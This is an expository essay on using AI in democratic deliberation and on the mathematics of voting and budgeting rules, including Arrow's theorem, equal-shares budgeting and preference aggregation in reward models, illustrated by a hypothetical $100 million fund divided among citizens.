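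Each person privately wrote an opinion. A language model then drafted several possible group statements, and a second model predicted how each member would rank them. The system combined the predicted rankings like ballots and showed the group the top drafts. Members ranked these themselves and wrote criticisms of the winner. The system used the criticisms to write a revised set of statements, and the members chose among them.

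The researchers also compared the system with human mediators by asking participants to write statements for their groups. Members preferred the AI's statement 56% of the time, and rated its statements as clearer and fairer. The share of groups whose members all took the same side of the question also rose, from about 23% before the process to about 39% afterwards. An online assembly of 200 people, recruited to resemble the British population, produced similar results.

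The researchers also checked whether the system's statements simply reflected majority opinion. The first drafts did, but the revised ones gave dissenters' criticisms more weight than their share of the group. That should interest the fifteen, though a more sympathetic statement would not by itself fund language tools.

A preference rate of 56% is a modest advantage, and the human mediators were not trained professionals. The members never spoke to one another and reached agreement by reading and correcting a text, which may be quicker than talking but gives people less chance to learn why others hold their views.

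Lazar and Manuali also worry that people may approve of AI-written compromises because the compromises are vague enough to hide a disagreement. They add that participants in such experiments have little at stake and have agreed to be open-minded. A later experiment gives some support to the first concern.

### AI representatives and simulated participants

People using the Habermas Machine still have to write opinions and criticisms for every question. In *Scaling public input on AI policy with pluralistic agents*, Anthis, Burke and colleagues (2026) tested a way to reduce this work. An AI agent interviews a person about a subject and then represents that person in a discussion with other people's agents. Another AI, the policy writer, drafts a joint policy and revises it as the discussion goes on. The researchers hope this will let people contribute to more decisions than they have time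 to discuss themselves, including ones that involve difficult technical material or confidential information.

The researchers first tried the process with simulated people. For each person, they drew characteristics such as age and occupation from the US distribution and had a language model write a matching life story. Agents representing these people held 1,000 discussions about rules for large groups of AI agents. Every discussion ended at the earliest permitted round because the agents had already agreed on a text.

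That looked too easy, so the researchers gave the agents a budget to divide among four priorities. On AI and privacy, for example, the priorities were work on consent, limits on government surveillance, collecting less data, and personal ownership of data. Serious disagreement then appeared. People can accept a sentence that mentions everyone's concerns, but giving more of a budget to one priority leaves less for the others.

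The researchers measured a person's influence by how closely the final budget matched the one that person wanted. They added up the differences between the two budgets, halved the total and subtracted it from 100. Suppose a citizen wanted 80% of the fund spent on health and 10% on each of the other two plans, and the group settled on 50%, 30% and 20%. The differences are 30, 20 and 10 points, which add up to 60. Half of that is 30, so the similarity is 100 − 30 = 70.

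In 5,947 simulated discussions, every character had one agent and every agent spoke once a round, but the agents did not have equal influence. Agents had more influence if their instructions told them to write longer messages, be less cooperative or ask for specific percentages. Asking for an honest percentage worked better than exaggerating. Speaking later in the round also helped. Influence also varied by model. Agents based on Claude Opus 5 had more influence than those based on four rival models, and agents based on Mistral Large had less. Whether an agent argued with logic or with personal stories made no significant difference.

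If the 100 citizens sent agents to discuss the fund, those who knew how to instruct their agents would do better. Everyone could learn the same tricks, but a discussion among 100 long-winded and uncooperative agents might be worse for all the citizens. Organisers could remove several of the advantages by fixing the length of messages, rotating the speaking order and giving everyone the same model.

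Anthis and colleagues then recruited 746 Americans to try three processes. In one, the person joined a discussion with four AI agents. In another, an agent interviewed the person and took their place in the discussion. In the third, a single AI interviewed the person and wrote a budget alone, using that interview and four simulated ones. Average satisfaction on a ten-point scale was 7.6 for taking part directly, 6.9 for being represented by an agent, and 6.1 for the single AI. Participants rated the first two processes about equally fair.

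According to the paper's summary, agents closed 68% of the gap in satisfaction between the single AI and taking part directly. That figure comes from a questionnaire participants filled in after each process. When participants compared the three processes side by side, their answers showed the agents closing only a little over half of the gap.

Even the people who took part directly were talking to machines, so neither figure shows how agents compare with a meeting of citizens. Participants were evenly split on whether they would prefer a discussion with other humans, which they had not tried, to using an agent. Many felt that their agent had represented them accurately, but one said it had been "steamrolled", and 80% were at least moderately worried that people would manipulate such a system. Participants' own budgets changed less when an agent spoke for them, by an average of 13.9 percentage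 points, compared with 15.4 when they took part directly. The gap is small, but the exercise was short and the discussion partners were artificial in both cases.

The simulated characters are useful for testing a procedure cheaply, and the experiments with them revealed a bias that would have been hard to find with a few hundred volunteers. But nobody has to live with the consequences of a simulated person's vote. If organisers filled empty places at an assembly with simulated residents, the real residents would have no more reason to accept the result.

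### How close AI should come to the decision

Lazar and Manuali conclude that language models should be kept away from formal democratic decisions. They distinguish four tasks that researchers have given the models: summarising what people say, combining opinions into a joint statement, representing individuals, and facilitating discussion. They ask whether each task serves the purposes of democracy, which include treating people as equals, giving them control over those who act for them, and giving the losers a reason to accept the result.

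Lazar and Manuali's main argument is that people on the losing side can check the result of a vote but not a language model's decision. If sixty hands go up for health and forty against, anyone can count them. If a model is given 100 opinions and produces a budget, people who dislike the budget can't check how the model arrived at it, and running the model again might produce a different one. People with a lot at stake would also have an incentive to plant text that manipulates the model. Lazar and Manuali think a procedure for settling conflicts must be fair, simple, secure, transparent and open to challenge, and that majority voting with constitutional protections meets this standard better than any language model could.

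They also object to AI representatives because citizens who delegate politics to an agent don't practise it, and lose the chance to change their minds by meeting people who disagree. An agent that faithfully repeated what Moralez believed before the first weekend in Snohomish County would have argued for stopping everything.

Summaries are a milder case, but Lazar and Manuali note that models tend to reproduce common points and miss rare ones. Suppose the citizens submit 1,000 comments about the fund, and one describes a woman who couldn't understand her midwife during a difficult birth. A summary of the main themes could easily omit that comment, though it might be the most important one. Models have improved greatly since Lazar and Manuali surveyed the research in mid-2024, so some of the errors they list may now be rarer. Their argument about the losers does not depend on such errors,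 because losers can't verify a good summary any more easily than a bad one.

That argument is strong against the single AI that wrote a budget alone, and against any scheme in which agents settle the matter without their owners present. It is weaker against the Habermas Machine, where people rank the statements themselves and could reject them all. The model still has considerable power there because people see only the compromises it produces, but so does a human chair who drafts the motion. Organisers can limit that power by letting participants submit their own drafts alongside the AI's.

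Enríquez and colleagues accept the rule that models should be kept at a distance from formal decisions. They want AI to prompt people to reflect before they post, to group and summarise thousands of contributions, and to keep discussions civil. Lazar and Manuali are also hopeful about uses outside formal institutions, such as helping people find information or follow a debate in a language they don't speak well. The fifteen would benefit from this language help before the fund had spent anything.

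### Groups that outlast the meeting

Some political scientists have a more basic objection to all these methods. They think researchers on AI and democracy pay too much attention to brief discussions among people with no particular interest in the result. In ordinary politics, people act through unions, congregations, parties and campaigns, which help them work out what they want and then bargain for it over many years. Members accept a defeat partly because they expect to take part in the next decision, whereas people in an assembly that meets for three weekends have no such expectation.

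The design of the American algorithm for allocating donated kidneys is an example of a longer process. Doctors and scientists dominated the early debate, but patients and donors' families gradually won a place in it. The groups disagreed about what fairness required, and the choice of the algorithm's weights could determine who lived. They took about a decade to reach a compromise that most could accept.

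ISAIAH, a coalition in Minnesota, includes churches, Islamic centres, childcare providers and rural groups. Their leaders meet every month to work through disagreements, which builds a kind of trust that recruiting people by letter could not. In 2022, the Supreme Court ended the constitutional right to abortion, which angered many of the coalition's progressive Christians and pleased many of its Muslim and rural members. The coalition stayed together, and the following year it helped to win a large package of social legislation in a state senate with a one-vote majority.

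These cases are persuasive evidence of what gives people power, but they were chosen because they succeeded. Lasting organisations can also be narrow or hostile to outsiders, and civic associations in Weimar Germany helped the Nazis rise. Such organisations represent people who have already organised, which displaced workers or speakers of a small language may not have done. A decade is a long time to spend on rules for a technology that changes every few months.

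The critics accept that assemblies can play a supporting role, and the two approaches can strengthen each other. If the fifteen formed an association, it could submit statements on Polis, give evidence to the panel of twelve, and still exist a year later to ask what had happened to the money. Members of the Snohomish County assembly recommended a permanent oversight board of technical experts, residents and county employees. Mhindra Lukka, an assembly member, wanted the board to classify AI systems by risk and plan their audits, because new problems would arise after the assembly ended.

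## Voting and budgeting rules that weigh competing aims

Once the citizens have discussed the fund, they need an aggregation rule, which turns their votes or rankings into one outcome. Different rules can produce different outcomes from the same ballots, so whoever picks the rule may also decide whose conception of the good prevails.

### Majorities that go in a circle

Suppose the panel of twelve has split into three equal groups:

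- Four members rank health first, then retraining, then language tools.
- Four rank retraining first, then language tools, then health.
- Four rank language tools first, then health, then retraining.

If the panel compares the plans two at a time, each vote splits eight to four: health beats retraining, retraining beats language tools, and language tools beat health. Whichever plan the panel adopts, two thirds of its members would prefer a particular alternative. The majority's preferences form a cycle even though each member's ranking is coherent. Condorcet, who also proved the jury theorem, described this problem in 1785.

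A chair can exploit a cycle by choosing the order of the votes. If she puts health against retraining and then puts the winner against language tools, language tools win. If she starts with retraining against language tools and then puts the winner against health, health wins. She can get any of the three plans this way, even if every vote is counted accurately.

This has probably happened in real legislatures. *An Analysis of Random Elections with Large Numbers of Voters* (2020) cites research that found cycles in the Swedish and Norwegian parliaments and among amendments to a US farm spending bill in 1953. Cycles seem uncommon elsewhere, although *Axioms for Defeat in Democratic Elections* (2020) cautions that there is too little research to say how common they are. In the data that *Collecting, Classifying, Analyzing, and Using Real-World Elections* (2022) analysed, 86% of elections had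 an option that beat every other head to head, and another 8% had one that lost to none.

The 100 citizens as a whole have no cycle, because sixty rank health first and it wins every comparison. Cycles also disappear when an odd number of voters are deciding a single quantity, such as how much of the fund to save, and each voter has a favourite amount and likes other amounts less the further they are from it. The median voter's favourite then beats every alternative. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Arrow’s Theorem* (2014) cites evidence that discussion sometimes moves people's preferences towards this pattern, but it is hard to see how discussion could place health, work and a language on a single scale.

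### What Arrow's theorem rules out

In 1951, the economist Kenneth Arrow asked whether any rule for combining rankings could avoid such trouble. He wanted the rule to meet five conditions:

- It works for any rankings that people might submit.
- It produces a ranking of the options, perhaps with ties, and never a cycle.
- If everyone prefers one option to another, the group's ranking agrees.
- There is no person whose preferences the group's ranking always follows.
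- The group's ranking of two options depends only on how people rank those two. Arrow called this the independence of irrelevant alternatives.

He proved that with three or more options, no rule meets all five.

Head-to-head majority voting fails because it can produce cycles, and many other familiar rules fail the independence condition. An example from Flanigan and Volić (2026), in *The New Mathematics of Democracy*, shows how much the choice of rule can matter. In a version applied to the fund, eleven panelists each rank four plans, including one to save the money.

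| Members | First | Second | Third | Fourth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | Health | Saving | Language | Retraining |
| 4 | Retraining | Language | Health | Saving |
| 1 | Language | Retraining | Health | Saving |
| 1 | Language | Retraining | Saving | Health |

Language tools win every head-to-head vote, though only two members rank them first. The Borda count gives an option three points for each first place, two for each second and one for each third. Health wins that count with 20 points to 19 for language tools. Instant-runoff voting repeatedly removes the option with the fewest first places and transfers its ballots to those members' next choices. Retraining wins the runoff by six votes to five.

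Suppose the panel drops the option of saving, which nobody ranked first. With two points for first place and one for second, language tools win the Borda count with 13 points, while health and retraining get 10 each. This reverses the order of health and language tools, even though no member has changed her mind about either.

Arrow's theorem shows that no rule can satisfy all five conditions for every possible set of rankings, but many sets cause no difficulty. Flanigan and Volić report that instant-runoff voting and head-to-head methods chose the same winner in more than 99% of about 3,000 real elections with ranked ballots. Majority voting between only two options meets all the conditions. The political scientist William Riker therefore went too far when he took the theorem to show that government by the will of the people is an incoherent idea. Arrow also let his rules use only rankings,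 because he thought it meaningless to compare the strength of different people's preferences. Amartya Sen replied that such comparisons may be justified when a planner is judging how well off people would be, and that they allow rules Arrow had excluded.

The theorem counts against the idea that a vote always has a single public will to discover. A minister who announced, based on the panel's eleven ballots, that the public had chosen health would have to admit that two other respectable rules produce different results.

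### Two ways to spend $100 million

The citizens don't have to choose a single winner, because the fund can pay for several projects. Suppose they vote for every project they support, with these results:

| Project | Cost | Supporters |
|---|---|---|
| Three health projects | $30 million each | The same 60 citizens for each |
| Retraining | $25 million | 25 |
| Language tools | $15 million | 15 |

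In participatory budgeting, residents vote on how to spend part of a public budget, usually a city's. Most cities that do this fund projects in order of votes until they can't afford any more. Under this rule, all three health projects would be funded, for $90 million. The remaining $10 million would not cover retraining or the language tools, so forty citizens would get nothing they had voted for.

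Peters, Pierczyński and Skowron, in *The Method of Equal Shares for Participatory Budgeting*, propose a rule that gives every voter control of an equal part of the money. It works as follows:

1. Divide the budget equally among the voters on paper. Each citizen controls $1 million, which can go only to projects she voted for.
2. Set aside any project whose supporters don't have enough left between them to pay for it.
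3. For each remaining project, split the cost among its supporters as equally as possible. A supporter who can't afford an equal part pays whatever she has left, and the others make up the difference.
4. Fund the project with the lowest price per supporter, and deduct the payments.
5. Repeat from step 2 until the supporters of the remaining projects can't afford any of them.

The price in steps 3 and 4 is the smallest number *ρ* for which the payments cover the cost *c*:

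min(*r*₁, *ρ*) + min(*r*₂, *ρ*) + … ≥ *c*

Here *r*₁, *r*₂ and so on are the amounts that the project's supporters have left.

A health project would cost each of its sixty supporters $500,000, whereas retraining and the language tools would cost their supporters $1 million each. The rule therefore funds one health project, then another at the same price per supporter. The sixty have now spent everything, so they can't buy the third. The twenty-five pay for retraining and the fifteen pay for the language tools, which brings the total to exactly $100 million.

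The principle behind this is proportionality. *The Complexity of Justified Representation with Additive Utilities* (2026) describes it as giving a sufficiently cohesive group that makes up a certain percentage of voters power over at least that percentage of the budget. The group's share depends on its size, regardless of need. If the language tools cost $20 million, the fifteen would be $5 million short and would get nothing, however badly they needed the tools.

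How officials package the projects matters too. If they listed health as one project costing $90 million, its supporters would control only $60 million and couldn't buy it. A majority of citizens would then get nothing, though the most-votes rule would still give them everything. Flanigan and Volić consider drawing up the project list an immensely powerful stage that researchers have studied comparatively little.

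Another problem arises when people vote for more than one cause. Suppose five of the fifteen supporters of the language tools also vote for the health projects. After helping to pay for two of those projects, each of the five has about $77,000 left. The fifteen now have only $10.4 million between them, which is too little to fund the language tools, so $15 million goes unspent.

Cities usually add a step to use up leftover money. *Evaluation of Project Performance in Participatory Budgeting* (2023) describes the version used in Wieliczka, Poland. Officials rerun the calculation with slightly larger imaginary shares each time, until no further project would fit within the real budget. If a round selects projects that cost too much, they use the previous round's result. In the example, the language tools become affordable once each share reaches about $1.31 million, and the total is again exactly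 $100 million.

### Equal shares in three towns

Wieliczka was the first place to use equal shares, in April 2023. Its 6,586 voters had a million złoty, about €220,000, to spend on environmental projects. According to *Wieliczka Zielony Milion ("Green Million") 2023* (2023), the rule funded 30 of the 64 projects and left 18% of voters with none of the projects they had voted for. Funding the projects with the most votes would have left 28% of voters with none, and the southern part of the municipality would have received nothing.

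Overlapping votes mattered there even with the extra step. A 100,000-złoty nature path lost because 43% of its supporters had also voted for a more popular scheme to restore green areas. After paying for that and other projects, the path's supporters had only 93,900 złoty left.

Later that year, 1,703 people in the Swiss city of Aarau voted on how to spend 50,000 francs. Pournaras, Majumdar and colleagues (2025), in *Upgrading Democracies with Fairer Voting Methods*, report that equal shares funded 17 of 33 projects, while the most-votes rule would have funded seven. But "Wild bees' paradise", the third most popular project, lost because it would have used 40% of the budget, even though a third of voters supported it. In Świecie, another Polish town, the second most popular project lost for a similar reason.

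*Fair Voting Outcomes with Impact and Novelty Compromises* (2024) finds more generally that equal shares tends to fund more projects, but less popular ones. That trade-off may be good when the projects are benches and flower beds, but it would be worse if the expensive project were a system for detecting disease outbreaks, which is useless until it is fully funded.

*An Empirical Analysis of Participatory Budgeting in Amsterdam* (Nelissen, 2023) recalculated 35 local budgets and found that equal shares did better on every measure of fairness studied but slightly reduced voters' total satisfaction. This is decent evidence that the rule does what its designers intended. But the sums in all these towns were tiny compared with $100 million, and companies seeking contracts from the fund would have a much stronger reason to look for weaknesses in the rule.

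### Total welfare, the worst off, and the product

Economists often compare budgets using a social welfare function, which ranks them by how well off they would leave people. Suppose the citizens can divide the fund in any proportions, and each gains one point for every million dollars spent on her preferred cause and none for money spent on other causes.

A rule that maximises total welfare adds up everyone's points. A million dollars produces 60 points if spent on health, 25 on retraining and 15 on language tools, so health gets all of it.

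Maximin makes the worst-off person as well off as possible. If one cause got less than the others, its supporters would be the worst off, so each cause gets a third of the money.

Nash welfare, named after the mathematician John Nash, multiplies people's points instead of adding them. *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* (Halpern, Micha and colleagues, 2026) compares an outcome that gives everyone 2 points with one that gives half the people 3 and the other half 1. The totals are equal, but multiplying one person's points from each half gives 4 for the even outcome and 3 for the uneven one. For the fund, the rule selects the amounts *h*, *r* and *l* that add up to 100 and maximise *h*⁶⁰ × *r*²⁵ × *l*¹⁵, which are 60, 25 and 15. If a small sum then moved from health to language tools, sixty people would each lose about a sixtieth of their points per million dollars and fifteen people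 would each gain about a fifteenth, so the proportional changes would cancel out.

| Rule | Health | Retraining | Language tools |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total welfare | $100 million | $0 | $0 |
| Nash welfare | $60 million | $25 million | $15 million |
| Maximin | $33.3 million | $33.3 million | $33.3 million |

Nash welfare gives the same division here as equal shares, and it avoids part of the dispute about comparing people. If experts decided that the fifteen's points should count double, each of their numbers would double under every budget, so the same budget would still have the highest product. With the same doubling, maximin would give the language tools only $20 million, because the fifteen would need less money to keep level with everyone else. The total rule would still give everything to health, but it would switch to language tools if the fifteen's points counted more than four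 times as much as other people's.

Under this rule, however, one person with zero points makes the whole product zero, so if a single citizen cared only about a project that nobody could build, every budget would score the same.

Maximin gives small groups a large share for their size, perhaps too large. If one of the sixty left the others and demanded money for a cause of her own, there would be four causes and hers would get $25 million. Rawls's principle of favouring the least advantaged avoids this result because it defines them by their place in society, not by whether they like a particular budget.

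### Counting how much people care

Most voting rules give no extra weight to people who care more about the outcome. One of the sixty might only slightly prefer a third health project, while one of the fifteen fears that her mother will never again understand a doctor. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Social Choice Theory*, Brighouse and Fleurbaey showed that in a choice between two options, total welfare is highest when each person's vote counts in proportion to her stake. But many people would exaggerate their stakes if organisers simply asked them.

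When voters have a limited number of points, exaggerating their support for one project leaves them fewer points for the others. Voters in Aarau had ten points to distribute, and *Fair Voting Methods as a Catalyst for Democratic Resilience* (Pournaras, 2025) explains that they had to support at least three projects so that nobody could put all ten on one. They could still give eight points to a favourite and one each to two others, but few divided their points so unevenly.

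Under quadratic voting, each extra vote a person casts on an issue uses more credits than the last. Casting *x* votes uses *x*² credits, so one vote uses 1 credit, two use 4 and ten use 100. If each vote is worth *v* credits to her, she does best by maximising *vx* − *x*², which gives *x* = *v*/2, so the number of votes she casts is proportional to how much she cares about the issue.

Suppose the citizens hold a separate yes-or-no vote on the language tools. Each of the 85 opponents values a vote at 2 credits, and each of the 15 supporters values one at 12. The opponents buy one vote each, 85 in total. The supporters buy six each, 90 in total, and win. In an ordinary vote they would lose 85 to 15.

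If people paid for votes with money, the rich could buy more votes without caring more about the outcome. Organisers can instead give everyone the same number of credits to spread over many decisions, but then how many credits a person uses on one decision depends on what else they want to influence. The rule also rewards groups that coordinate, because one person needs 100 credits to cast ten votes, while ten people casting one vote each need only 10 credits between them. Anyone who could register under several names would gain the same advantage.

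People can also misrepresent their preferences under ordinary rules. In the panel of eleven, health won the Borda count by 20 points to 19. Two of the members who favoured retraining could have moved health from third place to last, which would have cut its score to 18 and given the win to language tools, which they preferred. In the 1970s, Allan Gibbard and Mark Satterthwaite proved that somebody can sometimes gain by voting dishonestly under any rule that can produce three or more different winners, doesn't use chance and doesn't let one person decide the outcome. They didn't show that such situations are common, and a voter usually needs to know a good deal about other people's ballots to take advantage of one.

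Equal shares can also tempt voters to leave projects they like off their ballots. The nature path in Wieliczka might have won if some of its supporters had not also voted for the green areas. Flanigan and Volić note that proportional rules may encourage people to vote only for their top priorities.

In knapsack voting, each person submits a complete budget, and organisers fund the dollars that appear in the most budgets. People have no reason to lie if projects can be any size and each person wants the result to be as close as possible to her own budget. But if each citizen put everything into her favourite cause, all $100 million would go to health, because sixty budgets would contain every health dollar. The fifteen would get nothing for their cause, even if everyone voted honestly.

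### Training a chatbot as a kind of vote

AI developers also combine people's conflicting preferences, often without describing it as a vote. In a common method of training language models, people compare pairs of answers and say which they prefer. Developers fit a reward model, a program that scores answers, to these choices. They then train the language model to produce answers that score highly. The standard formula sets the scores so that the difference between them predicts how often people prefer one answer to the other:

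P(A preferred to B) = 1/(1 + e^(score of B − score of A))

This makes sense if the raters agree about what a good answer is and occasionally make mistakes. If they really disagree, a single score has to merge their views, and Halpern and colleagues explain that the result is closely related to the Borda count. With unlimited comparisons and a separate score for each answer, the reward model ranks answers by how often people prefer them to a randomly drawn alternative, which is a form of Borda score.

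Suppose 100 people rate three answers to the question of where the fund should go: "health", "split it between the plans", and a polite refusal to answer. Sixty people prefer "health", then "split it", then the refusal. Forty prefer "split it", then the refusal, then "health". People choose "health" over each alternative 60% of the time. They choose "split it" over "health" 40% of the time and over the refusal 100% of the time, an average of 70%. Training therefore favours "split it", although most people prefer "health".

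Many developers first replace each set of conflicting judgements with the majority's choice. This changes the voting rule to one named after Arthur Copeland, which counts how many head-to-head contests an answer wins. "Health" wins both of its contests, so a step that might look like routine data cleaning reverses the result, and training now favours "health".

Near-duplicate answers can also change which answer ranks first. If developers add three paraphrases of "split it" and people have no preference among the four versions, each version beats a random alternative only 58% of the time. "Health" still beats one 60% of the time and moves into first place. Halpern and colleagues describe a correction that gives less weight to answers in crowded regions, but someone must still decide how similar two answers must be to count as crowded.

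In practice, a reward model can't give every answer its own independent score, because it uses the same parameters to score them all. Halpern and colleagues report a proof that it can therefore rank an answer above one that every rater prefers, though the proof doesn't show how often this happens. Comparisons also leave out how strongly people feel. A population that is indifferent between two answers can produce the same data as one that is bitterly and evenly divided.

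Majority cycles can arise here too. Under the assumptions of *Statistical Impossibility and Possibility of Aligning LLMs with Human Preferences* (2025), they become almost certain as the number of possible answers grows. One remedy is to train the model to vary its answers. Given the cycle in the panel of twelve, it would recommend each plan a third of the time. This suits a chatbot that answers the same question many times, but the citizens can spend their fund only once.

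A model can also match the public's average opinion while misrepresenting every group within it. Wu and Bodhwani (2026), in *Pluralistic Alignment in Large Language Models*, imagine two groups of equal size, one that chooses an option 80% of the time and one that chooses it 20% of the time. A model that swapped the two groups' rates would still predict the overall figure of 50% perfectly.

In *Adaptive Pluralistic Alignment*, Freedman (2026) proposes that developers build a small reward model for each of many people, form a jury from these models, and have the jury vote on possible answers under a published rule. In a test with simulated people from different centuries, changing the jury or the voting rule could substantially change the outcome. People could at least see and dispute those choices, which is hard to do when developers pool all the ratings into one score. Written constitutions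 for AI models require similar choices, since somebody has to combine people's views about what to include, as the researchers did in Collective Constitutional AI.

### Who chooses the rule

The citizens now have several defensible rules and need a way to choose among them. They can't use the rules themselves to choose, because each comes out best by its own standard. The total-welfare rule produces the highest total welfare, maximin does the most for the worst off, and Nash welfare gives the highest product of individual welfare levels.

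If the citizens vote on which rule to use, they disagree again. The sixty do best under total welfare, which gives their cause $100 million, and the other forty do best under maximin. Total welfare would win a majority vote, even though the proportional division that Nash welfare produces is everyone's second choice and may seem a natural compromise. Total welfare would also win a Borda count, with 120 points to 100 for the proportional rule and 80 for maximin. *Democracy in the Era of Artificial Intelligence* (Pournaras, Majumdar and colleagues, 2026) observes that no established science determines what goal a society should optimise.

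People who disagree about outcomes may still agree on what makes a voting rule fair. In 1952, the mathematician Kenneth May listed four requirements for a rule that chooses between two options. It should handle any combination of votes, treat voters equally, treat the options equally, and respond when people change their votes in an option's favour. He proved that only majority rule meets all four. Someone who accepts these requirements therefore has a reason to accept majority rule before knowing which side will win. With three or more options, however, Arrow's theorem means that people must give up some attractive requirement, and they may disagree about which.

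It also helps to choose the rule early. A citizen who doesn't yet know what the proposals will be, or whether most people will share her priorities, has a reason to avoid rules that leave losers with nothing. In Aarau, people knew about equal shares before they proposed projects. They also proposed cheaper projects, which on average would have taken about half as large a share of the budget as those in earlier participatory budgets elsewhere. But choosing early does less for people who already know they are in a minority. Everyone knows that the fifteen won't become the majority language group by next year.

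Citizens can also try a rule and see whether they like it. *Designing Digital Voting Systems for Citizens* (2023) describes a laboratory experiment that helped Aarau choose its ballot and voting rule. Pournaras and colleagues surveyed voters there and found that support for equal shares over the most-votes rule rose from 54% before the vote to 80% afterwards. Even people who had wanted the wild bees' paradise tended to prefer equal shares, under which it lost. However, only 808 people answered the later survey, and just over half of voters said they understood how the rule picked winners. Voters may have judged the rule mainly by its results, so the survey gives little assurance that they would support it after a result they disliked.

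Rules can also be combined. *Mixed Voting Rules for Participatory Budgeting* (2026) studies schemes that select some projects in advance and use equal shares for the rest of the budget. The citizens might fund the most popular project first, a health project costing $30 million, and divide the remaining $70 million by equal shares. They would then have to decide whether the first project's cost counts against its supporters' shares. Few voters would notice this detail, but it determines whether the other forty people get anything. If the cost counts, the citizens again get two health projects, retraining and the language tools. If it doesn't, everyone has $700,000 left. The sixty can buy another health project, but the twenty-five have only $17.5 million and the fifteen only $10.5 million, so neither group can afford its own project.

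No argument shows that the citizens must stop at a particular point in this series of choices. In practice they can stop when enough of them accept the authority of some body, such as an elected parliament, to choose a rule, as long as that body can change the rule later if it works badly. The sixty might agree to equal shares if they expect to be outvoted on other matters, or if they think the twenty-five and the fifteen would otherwise stop cooperating. If they expect to win every vote and need nothing from the others, their only reason to agree is their sense of fairness.

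## Protecting minorities and keeping the losers' consent

A sense of fairness does little to protect people like the fifteen, who could cast an equal vote every year and lose every time. Abizadeh argues in *Counter-Majoritarian Democracy* that members of persistent minorities are not political equals, because having greater numbers is a form of power. On this view, departing from strict majority rule can make a democracy more equal. The usual ways of doing so all have drawbacks, and some would protect the fifteen less than they seem to.

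### Supermajorities, vetoes and local budgets

If the citizens required 80% support, as the assembly in Snohomish County did, the sixty could no longer pass a budget that funded only health. But they could keep $70 million for health, offer $30 million for retraining to win over the twenty-five, and pass that budget with 85 votes. The fifteen could block it alone only if the threshold were above 85%, but then any other fifteen citizens could block a budget that paid for language tools. A high threshold also favours whoever loses least by waiting, because a deadlock would leave the money unspent and displaced workers without retraining.

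A group's veto power can depend on its size. *k-Approval Veto* (2025) describes the simplest version, in which each person votes against one option. With *n* voters and *m* options, no option that more than *n*/*m* voters rank last can win. If there are three plans, 34 of the 100 citizens must rank a plan last to be sure of blocking it, so this veto would not help the fifteen.

In *Where Should Society Draw the Line?*, Dong, Kraiczy and colleagues (2026) study a more flexible veto, which lets a group block a share of the options roughly equal to its share of the voters. A group of *s* out of *n* voters can block an option if all of them find it unacceptable and prefer more than 1 − *s*/*n* of the listed options to it. For the fifteen, that means more than 85%. On a list of ten budgets, they prefer nine (90%) to the one they like least, so they can block it. They prefer only eight (80%) to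 the next worst, so that one stays. If an official listed four budgets with nothing for language tools, three would survive.

An option can pass this veto without being popular. Dong and colleagues tested the veto on 319 sets of four AI-written answers to ethical questions, which people had ranked and could mark as unacceptable. In 52 sets, it accepted an answer that fewer than half of the people approved. A rule that instead accepted every answer approved by at least half let through an answer that a minority should have been able to block in 50 sets.

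The researchers' preferred rule avoids both faults by comparing the number of objectors with the number of people who approve the option. If all 85 other citizens approve a budget, the 15 objectors count as 15/85, or about 18%, and can still block only the worst of the ten. If only 60 approve, the objectors count as 15/60, or 25%, and can block the second worst too. A majority can block anything it disapproves of. The rule assumes that people report their views honestly, and somebody still has to choose from the list of acceptable budgets it produces.

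A veto for the group a decision affects most would be simpler and much stronger. The fifteen could refuse every budget that left out language tools, but they could also hold out for $40 million. The displaced workers would have a good case for a veto too, and somebody would have to decide which groups qualified. Such vetoes work better for narrower questions. If speakers of the language could forbid developers to train a translation tool on recordings of their religious songs, everyone else would lose little.

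Smaller communities could also decide for themselves. Abizadeh defends federalism by arguing that real equality sometimes requires unequal procedures. Suppose the fifteen live in a valley with five other people, and the valley receives $20 million to spend as it likes. The fifteen can now pay for the language tools, but the five have become a minority. If the fifteen were scattered across the country, a local budget would not help them, but proportional budgeting would still give them a share. Local budgets, like cash payments, are also a poor way to pay for disease surveillance.

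### Who sets the moral limits

None of these rules would reliably stop 99 citizens from barring the hundredth from every clinic. Preventing that requires a right that no vote may override. *Alignment as Jurisprudence* (2026), which compares constitutions for AI models with constitutional law, draws on the legal philosopher Ronald Dworkin, who thought judges should give less weight to the majority's wishes when a minority's rights were at stake.

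People disagree about what those limits should be and who should set them. Kazeev and Phan (2026), in *Align AI to Our Aspirations, Not Our Flaws*, oppose leaving the limits on AI systems' behaviour to negotiation. They reject, for example, the proposal in *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (2024), which favours standards that developers could justify to every stakeholder on grounds nobody could reasonably reject. They reply that if the people negotiating hold harmful values, the procedure may endorse those values.

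They cite surveys to show that this is a practical worry. About 30% of adults worldwide think that raising a child properly requires physical punishment. In Iraq and Lebanon, fewer than half of respondents said that accepting a bribe at work is never justifiable. Kazeev and Phan blame corrupt institutions rather than bad character, since people sensibly adapt to such institutions. But a public that had adapted this way might see little wrong with officials steering the fund's contracts to their relatives.

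Kazeev and Phan want a fixed minimum standard for all AI systems. A system should solve people's problems competently, within limits set by factual accuracy, honesty and the rule of law. Evaluators can check these qualities without relying on popular opinion, for instance by scoring a system's forecasts. Beyond this standard, systems should adapt to people's values on questions such as how to weigh economic growth against conservation. The choice between clinics and language tools seems to be a similar question, so the minimum standard would not settle it.

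The floor also seems too minimal to justify some of the paper's own examples. Physical punishment in the home is lawful in more than 130 jurisdictions. An accurate system would report the evidence that such punishment harms children. But concluding that parents should stop also requires weighing that harm against whatever the parents hope to achieve, and none of the four standards determines how to do that.

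A defender of procedures can reply that somebody must also choose the floor, and that this choice lacks justification in the same way as letting one official divide the fund. Steingrüber and Baum describe ways to split the work between the public and experts. For example, the public could say which considerations matter, and experts could add any it had missed or veto particular ones.

Kazeev and Phan accept some of this. They grant that any defence of their standards comes from within a tradition. They also rely on a procedure themselves, since they want developers to publish each version of the floor with reasons so that affected communities, researchers and regulators can challenge it. They say that benchmarks, audits and safety institutes already govern the floor in practice, but the fifteen have no vote in any of those. Kazeev and Phan are right that a fair process can approve something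 vile. That is a reason to make some limits hard to change, but it doesn't show who should write them.

The citizens would find it easier to agree on limits if they could defend basic rights without first agreeing on what makes a life go well. *Artificial Intelligence, Values and Alignment* (2020) suggests that people already do this with human rights. Some support them because they believe human life is sacred, others because they believe in a contract between citizen and state, and others because rights have a good record of promoting welfare and preventing harm. Rawls called this an overlapping consensus. Such a consensus is easier to find on rights in general than on particular rights. For example, Kazeev and Phan report that 67 countries still criminalise consensual same-sex relations.

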